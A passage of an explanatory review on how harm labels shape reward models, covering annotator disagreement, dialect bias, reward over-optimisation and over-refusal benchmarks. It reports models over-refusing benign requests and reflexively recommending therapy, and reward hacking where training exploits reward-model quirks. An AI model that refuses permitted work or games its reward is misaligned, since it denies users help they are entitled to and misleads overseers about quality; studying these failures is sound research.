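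The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for this, while another spread the scores across 3, 4 and 5.

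In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The most lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. The strictest emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for clear limits only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from incompatible clinical outlooks, which more training would not remove.

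The interviews support that explanation for the scores on limits, but the evidence for the other qualities is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high scores for harm as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's very high harm scores could therefore mean the responses were very dangerous or hardly dangerous.

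The experts disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points. They disagreed least about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where the figure was 0.46. The researchers emphasise that disagreement was greatest where a mistake could be fatal, but the gap between the categories is modest.

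Part of this disagreement would not affect a reward model fitted to comparisons. If one psychiatrist scores every response a point lower than another, the study's intraclass correlation counts the difference as disagreement, but both may still prefer the same response in every pair. The difference would affect safe/unsafe labels, because a stricter person will label more responses unsafe.

### From a 60/40 split to near-uniform behaviour

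Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives A a score that is higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

The reward gap of 0.41 fairly reflects the narrow majority of annotators who preferred A. But its effect on the trained model depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. At the optimum, the odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.41/β). If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model produces A rather than B about 98 percent of the time.

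| Annotators who prefer A (%) | Score gap | A chosen at β = 1 (%) | A chosen at β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.04 | 51 | 60 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 55 | 88 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 60 | 98 |
| 75 | 1.10 | 75 | more than 99.9 |

With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split. A smaller β turns a slight majority into a near-certain choice. The percentages only illustrate the direction and size of the effect, because real training stops before the optimum and a chatbot has many more than two possible responses. The starting odds also matter. If the model initially chose A only 10 percent of the time, the same scores and β = 0.1 would bring it to about 87 percent.

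The score also can't show why the annotators split. All of them may have found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards A, or 60 percent may have been certain about A and 40 percent equally certain about B. Both situations produce the same comparisons, gap of 0.41 and trained model. Choosing A nearly every time is reasonable in the first case, but in the second it means the chatbot almost always gives an answer that 40 percent of annotators firmly reject.

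Comparisons also don't record how strong people's preferences are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the poorer minority, the information may determine whether they can afford college.

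Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. Including the information benefits users by 3.2 points on average. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without it higher by ln(4), or about 1.39. Training would then teach the chatbot to omit the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if annotators compare randomly chosen pairs and there is unlimited data, the fitted scores rank each response by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because the comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. But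 giving strong feelings more weight can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

Borda voting can also reward voters who misreport their preferences. An annotator who wanted to influence a chatbot could similarly exaggerate their preferences, especially where 20 people supply 80 percent of the data, or about 4 percent each.

### Is disagreement noise?

The usual practice is to treat disagreement as error and average it out, which works well if each text has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently. If each BeaverTails worker had a 10 percent chance of giving the wrong safety label, two workers would agree about 82 percent of the time, which matches the observed rate. A majority vote of three would be wrong 3 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, agreement on the harmlessness comparisons would imply an error rate of 27 percent per worker, which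 a vote of three would cut to 18 percent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, despite disagreement, the fitted scores rank responses correctly if people's judgements vary around the average benefit in the same way for every response. Bai and colleagues' reward model is an encouraging example. It learned from workers who often disagreed with the researchers, but it still outscored the average person on their separate test.

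Some disagreement is clearly error, as when some DICES raters judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Annotator traits explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms, so developers should not assume that each dissenting label expresses the values of a social group. A chatbot also has to give some answer, even if its users would never agree on one.

The argument for keeping disagreement is that the conditions for averaging often fail. Black and White raters did not make independent errors about the lynching conversation, and hiring more people from one group would have made the label more stable without making it more representative. The strictest psychiatrist applied one standard consistently. In such cases, averaging can produce a score that reflects nobody's judgement. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy decision because it determines which mistakes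 a chatbot makes and who is exposed to them.

Developers could cheaply separate some of these causes by giving annotators the same item twice, a few weeks apart. If annotators contradict themselves, the cause is probably carelessness or a difficult item. If they repeat their first answers and still disagree with each other, the rule may be unclear or their values may differ. No such test is reported for any of the training datasets in the earlier sections.

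### Votes, guidelines and models of each annotator

Majority vote is the simplest remedy and needs no new kind of model, but it makes the scores more extreme. If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, and three people vote on each of many similar pairs, A wins the majority in about 65 percent of the pairs. The fitted gap between the two scores grows from 0.41 to 0.61. With a hundred voters per pair, A would win nearly every time, and the reward model would score the responses as if almost everyone preferred A. Developers who collect several judgements per pair can avoid this by training on all of them, or on the proportion of annotators who chose each response.

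Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's model, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group would object. That protects minorities from harms that others overlook. But the added rules can only mark more conversations as unsafe, so a chatbot trained with them would probably refuse more requests, including some that the same groups want answered.

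Better guidelines and careful relabelling help with mistakes and ambiguity. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, chosen because a strong guard model had misclassified many of them. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding written descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. The gain from relabelling is small, but it suggests that some of the original labels were wrong. Many of the replaced labels came from GPT-4. The new annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which is unsurprising for borderline prompts.

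A more ambitious remedy is to model each annotator separately. In jury learning, a 2022 method that Oesterling and colleagues discuss, a model learns to predict individual annotators' judgements, and developers choose how to combine the predictions. For example, they could give each group of annotators equal weight, even if one group supplied most of the labels. Choosing the weights is still a value judgement, but outsiders can see and dispute it.

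Modelling individual annotators requires many labels from each person. Li and colleagues used 100 ratings per person, and their predictions were still off by a fifth of the scale. The method also can't represent people who weren't hired as annotators, so a model of Anthropic's 20 most active workers would reflect only those 20 people's judgments. Giving each user a personal standard of harm would also require the chatbot to know something about the user, and some people would get a more permissive chatbot than others think they should have.

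Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start and storing it with their ratings. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its work. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot would find that choice much harder because they don't know whether the next user will be in crisis. The researchers also propose sending cases with high disagreement to a person or making the chatbot more cautious in those cases. This keeps useful information, but it requires staff to review the cases, and extra caution can mean refusing help to someone who needs it.

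### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy works even if nobody recorded who gave each label. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In the simpler version, the distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

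where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this to comparisons should give a wide distribution to responses that some people like and others reject.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 data after mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and hiding which question each worker had answered. Differences between responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores on helpfulness data alone, 77 percent on harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture reflected the conflict between the two standards, although nothing in the model's input identified them.

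Developers can use the spread to make the reward cautious. The researchers used the 1st percentile, the score that a response would exceed 99 percent of the time, instead of the mean. Suppose a detailed answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Using the mean would favour the answer, but its 1st percentile is about −3.7 and the refusal's is about −1.2, so the refusal gets the higher reward.

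The team then collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher.

| Reward model | Harmful response preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary, mixed data | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
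| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Full distribution, using the mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Full distribution, using the 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The "full distribution" version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores instead of assuming a bell curve. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they used the mean. The improvement came from using the cautious percentile, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about 2 points compared with the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards in this test, so the results show only which responses the reward would favour.

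The hidden disagreement in this experiment was also unusually clear because workers had answered two different questions. Disagreement between people who answer the same question may be harder to detect. A wide distribution of scores can come from careless labels, a vague rule or a conflict of values, and scoring by the 1st percentile penalises all three equally. An answer about safer drug use that most people find valuable and a few find dangerous would get a low score, and a refusal that nobody much likes or dislikes could score higher.

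## Whose language does the reward mark down?

Mistakes in harm labels do more damage when they fall unevenly on different kinds of text, as they did in several widely used hate-speech datasets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap (2019) found that toxicity ratings rose with surface markers of African-American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes a similar comparison of classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. Welbl and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that toxicity classifiers give AAE higher scores on average.

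### How a group's name becomes a sign of harm

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for these correlations. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language. People also direct many toxic comments at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments that really are toxic. This second problem would remain even if every label were correct.

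Suppose that 40 percent of the texts naming a certain group are harmful, compared with 10 percent of the rest, and that people label all of them correctly. The odds of harm are six times as high when the name appears, so a simple classifier that gives each word a weight would learn a weight of ln(6), or about 1.8, for the name. If the other words in a harmless sentence suggest a 20 percent chance of harm, adding the name raises it to 60 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

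If developers subtract this classifier's logit from the reward, a response that names the group scores 1.8 lower than an otherwise equal one that doesn't. At the optimum with β = 1, training makes the response that names the group six times less likely relative to the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 60 million times less likely.

The KL penalty does little to protect rare topics. If the starting model names the group in 1 percent of its responses, a trained model that never names it but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence from the starting model of only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01.

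A modern reward model takes context into account, so it can learn that the word "Muslim" is harmless in a recipe for Eid. But its training data must include enough harmless texts that use the word.

### The 2021 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 medium less toxic:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, the activation-steering method that Welbl and colleagues also used
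- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four relied on toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The bias appeared even though the researchers had removed comments that between 10 and 50 percent of annotators called toxic, so most of the remaining labels had fairly broad support.

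They then measured the model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets (higher perplexity means worse prediction). Detoxifying the model with PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in mainstream (White-aligned) English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English. After detoxification with GeDi at a strong setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

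Some of the increase probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. This mismatch could hurt AAE more if the comments contain little of it, and the lack of AAE in the training data would then be as much a cause as the labels.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations got worse by more for AAE, mainly because the models changed the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in AAE.

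Welbl and colleagues found a similar decline in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on web text from which they had removed documents with high toxicity scores. Filtering made the model worse at predicting tweets in both dialects, but the decline was larger for AAE, which made up only 0.07 percent of the unfiltered collection. Among ethnic groups, filtering also did the most damage to predictions of sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. The unfiltered model's prediction loss was almost identical for sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering it was higher for sentences about the women.

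The researchers also prompted both models with tweets and compared Perspective API's scores with human ratings. The filtered model in the table is the one with the strictest threshold.

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | Mainstream prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Perspective rates at least one of 25 continuations toxic | Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Chance that Perspective rates at least one of 25 continuations toxic | Filtered | 0.22 | 0.14 |
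| Average human toxicity score (0 to 1) | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human toxicity score (0 to 1) | Filtered | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored both models as more toxic when the prompt was in AAE, while people rated the two dialects about the same. The human scores come from only 100 samples per cell, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a modest difference could still exist. The two measures also aren't directly comparable, because one uses the worst of 25 continuations and the other uses an average.

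Similarly, 30.2 percent of the filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This helps explain why human raters so often rejected the high scores that remained after strong detoxification.

Prediction loss can also fail to reflect a bias at all. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's samples, it can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n on a document of n tokens. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. The same limit would apply even to a filter that rejected text merely for mentioning female actors.

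Both teams used filtering, fine-tuning or steering, not reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the labels, not from any particular technique, and expect other ways of controlling a model's output to share it. That is a reasonable prediction for a reward built on the same labels, but neither team tested it, and their models only continued text rather than answering users.

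### Single words under ten reward models

More recent work examines reward models directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

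A 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder". It ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among words for killers and massacres. Another model from the same developer, based on Llama 3.2, ranked "homosexuals" second to last, mostly among fragments of computer code.

These plural nouns alone are poor evidence, because many people find them offensive and a low score could reflect that. Comparing the models' rankings with human ones avoids this problem. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the users' choices but 6,591st on average in the reward models' scores.

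Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be the cause. If group names appear mostly in responses that annotators rejected, a reward model may learn to score the names low even in a positive answer. The models' low ranking of sexual terms fits this explanation. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for users and 5,913th for the models.

But "Electronics" fell from 78th to 3,966th, and it is hard to see why harmlessness training would penalise electronics. The models' developers also documented their training data too poorly for anyone to trace a score to a particular set of labels. Some of the differences between reward models come from their base models, and the website's users aren't a representative sample.

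The experiment shows that a group's name can score very low without any hostile words around it, but not how much the name would lower the score of a full response. Reward models learn from whole answers, and a one-word answer naming an ethnic group is an odd reply to the question. In a paragraph about the civil rights movement, the surrounding text might cancel the effect. Christian and colleagues also searched for low-scoring answers of a few tokens and found "Jews" in some of them, both for the question about the greatest thing ever and for the one about the worst. Only the first result suggests a problem, because "Jews" should score low as an answer to the second question.

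### Dialect in full responses

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on complete prompts and responses. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is marked as better, and rewrote them in African American English using software that applies grammar and spelling rules.

Accuracy at picking the better response fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one pair, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but in the AAE version it scored the response that gave out a PIN higher. So a reward model that handles a dialect badly can be too lenient with it as well as too strict.

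All 17 reward models scored responses in mainstream English above their African American English (AAE) versions, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the prompt was in AAE, which would push a model trained on these scores to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what AAE speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

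The rewritten text may also have sounded unnatural. In earlier tests of one of the two rewriting tools, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, the preference for mainstream English largely disappeared: six models favoured it, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, unlike what a reward model normally scores.

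The results therefore give good evidence that reward models are less accurate on altered text, and weaker evidence that they give lower scores to AAE as people write it. Harm labels may not be the cause in either case. Mire and colleagues point to the scarcity of AAE in preference data, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to score common words higher, which would mean lower scores for any unfamiliar spelling.

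### Explaining why something is hateful

A content moderator may need to explain why a post is offensive, which often means stating the stereotype behind it. One post in *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) is a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. To explain why the joke is offensive, the moderator has to mention the stereotype about race and unemployment.

The researchers had four language models write three versions of an explanation for each of 30,899 posts. For the first version, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also saw whether people had labelled the post offensive, and for the third, it also saw which group the post targeted and what stereotype it implied. One general reward model preferred the third version to the second in only 23 percent of pairs, and another did so in only 28 percent. Their scores also tended to fall as the language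 became more negative, and explanations with the offensive content toned down received 37 percent higher rewards on average.

People's preferences were much less lopsided. In a check on 200 posts, annotators preferred the third version to the second for 59 percent of the offensive ones. The majority was narrow, and the team discarded many of the annotations for poor quality, but the reward models clearly leaned the other way.

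To correct this, Vecchi and colleagues started with a reward model that scores several qualities separately, including truthfulness and safety. They fitted two new sets of weights for these scores, one for offensive posts and one for harmless posts, to pairs in which the better-informed explanation counted as the winner. The new model preferred the third version to the second in 79 percent of pairs.

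This corrects the original bias but may go too far, since people preferred that version far less consistently. The 79 percent figure measures agreement with the researchers' assumed order, not with individual human choices. The researchers used the model only to evaluate explanations, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The earlier studies don't show whether training against a reward model passes its bias on to the trained model. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using a general reward model rather than one trained on harm labels. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male, and scored the same answer under both prompts in each pair.

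The same answer got a higher score under the white prompt in 69.0 percent of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8 percent. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. This constant advantage cancels out in GRPO, which compares answers only within a prompt. A harm penalty caused by the prompt's dialect also cancels out if it lowers every answer's score equally.

A smaller but meaningful part of the difference arose because answers scored slightly higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model therefore favoured answers tailored to the person's race or gender, even though the researchers had chosen requests where neither should change the advice.

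A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, first fine-tuned only on conversations that didn't mention people, was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. General response quality improved, but the gap between demographic groups on yes/no decisions grew, and AI graders found more stereotypes, changes of tone and irrelevant remarks about race or gender. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's small preferences. It doesn't establish the size of the effect for a harmlessness reward, where the bias may be in how the reward model scores words in the response itself.

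### Attempts at repair

The earliest fix changes the labelling. Sap told annotators a tweet's probable dialect or its author's likely race, and those told the dialect were significantly less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive. This addresses annotators' misreadings, but not the many real insults that contain a group's name.

Some groups use reclaimed slurs safely among themselves, and knowing who wrote a tweet helps an annotator recognise this. It is less clear how to apply this to a chatbot's output. Welbl and colleagues did not give their annotators such information, arguing that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed terms, though they accept that some applications would need a different rule.

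Developers can also add harmless examples until a group's name no longer predicts harm. In the invented dataset, where 40 percent of the texts naming a group are harmful, lowering the rate to 10 percent would mean adding 3,000 harmless texts for every 1,000 that name the group. Developers would have to repeat this for every group and dialect they wanted to protect. Balancing may also leave some bias, since reward models still favour long answers even after researchers balance the data for length, according to Christian and colleagues.

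Developers can make the extra examples more targeted. For *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify features that raise a reward model's score. They picked out features unrelated to quality, added them to answers that people had rejected, and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. The retrained model was less swayed by superficial features in tests and kept most of its general accuracy. They did not test dialects or identity groups. To correct a wrongful penalty on a feature such as AAE, developers would have to reverse the procedure and add the feature to the preferred answers.

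Developers can also build fairness into a reward model's training objective. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) treats the reward model as a classifier that is correct when it scores the human-preferred response higher, and requires similar performance across demographic groups. This could narrow an accuracy gap like the one Mire and colleagues measured. But if annotators wrongly marked AAE as harmful, a reward model could satisfy an equal-accuracy rule by reproducing their mistakes.

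Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and altered how training uses it. Their simplest change to the reward was to average an answer's scores under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other gets 6, more than an answer that scores 5 under both, so averaging doesn't directly penalise unequal treatment.

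Their most successful method adds a penalty for the difference between two groups of answers. If x is the prompt about a woman and x′ the prompt about a man, with answers y and y′, the penalty is

½ · (mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, swapped y′))² + ½ · (mean r(x′, y′) − mean r(x′, swapped y))²

Each bracket scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so any constant advantage the reward model gives to one prompt cancels out, leaving the difference between the answers.

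This method received the best ratings from the AI graders and kept most of the gain in general quality. Doubling the strength of the penalty further reduced the gap on yes/no decisions but lowered both the reward and the graders' ratings. All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. Each also requires someone to decide when race or gender should matter. The researchers put 379 of their 2,582 prompt pairs in a separate category because the correct answer depends on race or gender, as when a person's sex changes a health risk.

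## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against the reward?

A reward model's mistakes do little damage early in training, when the model being trained still writes much as it did before. As training continues, it produces more high-scoring responses, including some that score highly only because of those mistakes. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the score after people have stopped finding the responses better.

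### Two reward models that stop agreeing

A language model can earn a high score by exploiting quirks in the data used to fit its reward model. To look for this without paying for new judgements, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained language models against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. If a language model had exploited quirks in the first half of the data, the second reward model should score it lower than the first did.

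The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. They then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving the trained model the higher average score. In tests of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The researchers acknowledged that this test can miss a problem, because two reward models fitted to similar data may make the same mistake. So they also had crowdworkers compare versions of the model saved at different points in training. Helpfulness ratings improved a great deal, but did not match the reward model's predictions.

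### How the true score rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

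The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at a divergence of 20. At a divergence of 148 the gold score is back to zero, its starting level. Developers who watched only the reward would see steady progress the whole way.

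A similar formula, d · (a − b · d), fits best-of-n, a method that samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it held when they later tested n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The language model's size made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

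Ordinary random error would not produce this fall in quality. If the reward were the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, each extra point of reward would add only half a point of quality on average, but more training would still never make the responses worse. A fall suggests that the reward model consistently overrates some kinds of response, and that training leads the model to produce more of them.

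The same curve appears in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

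Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the most that training can improve a model is

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, K is the divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't help, because the labels contain no more information to exploit.

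Logarithms grow slowly, so collecting more comparisons raises the limit only slightly. Starting from 44,000 comparisons, about as many as in Anthropic's harmlessness data, doubling the number raises the limit by 3 percent, and collecting ten times as many raises it by 10 percent. These figures assume that p is 1, the most favourable case. The safe amount of divergence grows just as slowly.

The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so developers can learn nothing from a label about a response that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalise to new text, but the formula's shape still fitted the researchers' experiments closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

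Both teams worked with general requests rather than harm labels and used a reward model in place of people. Their results indicate that over-optimisation of a harmlessness reward is very likely, but don't show how soon it would begin.

### Why refusal is the easy way to score well

A model can be harmless by giving the same short refusal to every harmful request, but to be helpful it needs a different answer for each question. These curves don't capture this weakness of harmlessness.

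This is how Bai and colleagues' model reached the top of the labelled range on harmlessness, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while it still had room to improve on helpfulness. No single stopping point would have suited both, and the researchers concluded that the model was both over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

They blamed this imbalance for their earlier models' tendency to recommend therapy to any displeased user. Therapy is sensible advice for someone in crisis but useless to someone annoyed by a late train. Few annotators would call it harmful even then, so a harmlessness score does little to discourage it.

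Unlike the reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which gave high scores to responses that the gold model rated poorly, this one may be predicting the annotators' judgements correctly. People asked which of two replies is more harmful will rarely pick the refusal. A second reward model fitted to the other half of the data would agree with the first, so the split-half test would not detect anything wrong.

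### When the data changes between rounds

Harm labels describe text that models have already written, but training changes what the model writes. For example, Dai and colleagues trained a cost model for each of Safe RLHF's three rounds. They also trained and tested one on an even mixture of data from all three.

| Accuracy of the cost model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
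| Classifying a response as safe or unsafe (%) | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |
| Picking the more harmful of two responses (%) | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |

The cost model misclassified 4.4 percent of responses in the first round and 15.5 percent in the second. The original Alpaca-7B gave clearly safe and clearly unsafe answers in roughly equal numbers, but after a round of training the answers were mostly safer. Many of the old prompts no longer drew an unsafe answer, so the researchers added attack prompts of their own that did. The experiment can't separate the new model's effect on the error rate from that of the new prompts.

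The drop shows that the judgement had become harder, even for a cost model trained on the new data. The problem is probably worse for developers who don't collect new labels, because they would be using the first cost model on responses unlike any in its training data.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as harmful answers become rare. People judged 2.45 percent of the final model's responses harmful. If the third cost model made mistakes at its test-set rate of 14 percent on both safe and unsafe responses, then out of 1,000 responses it would correctly flag about 21 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 138 safe ones. Nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The real rate of false alarms could be lower, because the test set contained many deliberately difficult examples. But as the model becomes safer, more of the remaining penalty falls on harmless text, and further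 training mostly teaches the model to avoid looking harmful.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Benchmarks for over-refusal consist of prompts that look unsafe but are safe to answer. Two of the best known are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). The usual measure is the percentage of these prompts that a model refuses.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several such benchmarks. Each model received each prompt once, in a new conversation, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

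| Benchmark | Lowest refusal rate (%) | Highest refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject | 15.2 | 45.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to separate the leading models, but it still reveals when a reward is too crude. For example, a yes/no safety reward made a DeepSeek model refuse about a quarter of XSTest's prompts. The higher refusal rates on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret, because some of their prompts may be borderline enough that reasonable people would accept a refusal.

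A low refusal rate is not good if the model also helps with dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of 141 prompts about biological research, scores models on the share of dual-use prompts they refuse minus the share of benign prompts they refuse. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. A model that refuses 50 percent of the dual-use prompts and 40 percent of the benign ones scores 0.10. Another that refuses 30 percent and 2 percent scores 0.28, although it refuses fewer prompts of both kinds. The score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which many biologists would dispute.

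Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how several models responded to both harmful and benign requests. The company tested requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, first with no standing instructions and then with those it uses on claude.ai.

| Model | Benign requests refused, no instructions (%) | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no instructions (%) | Benign requests refused, claude.ai (%) | Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai (%) |
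|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 94.67 | 0.34 | 99.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 | 96.34 | 0.47 | 98.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 96.67 | 1.54 | 99.20 |
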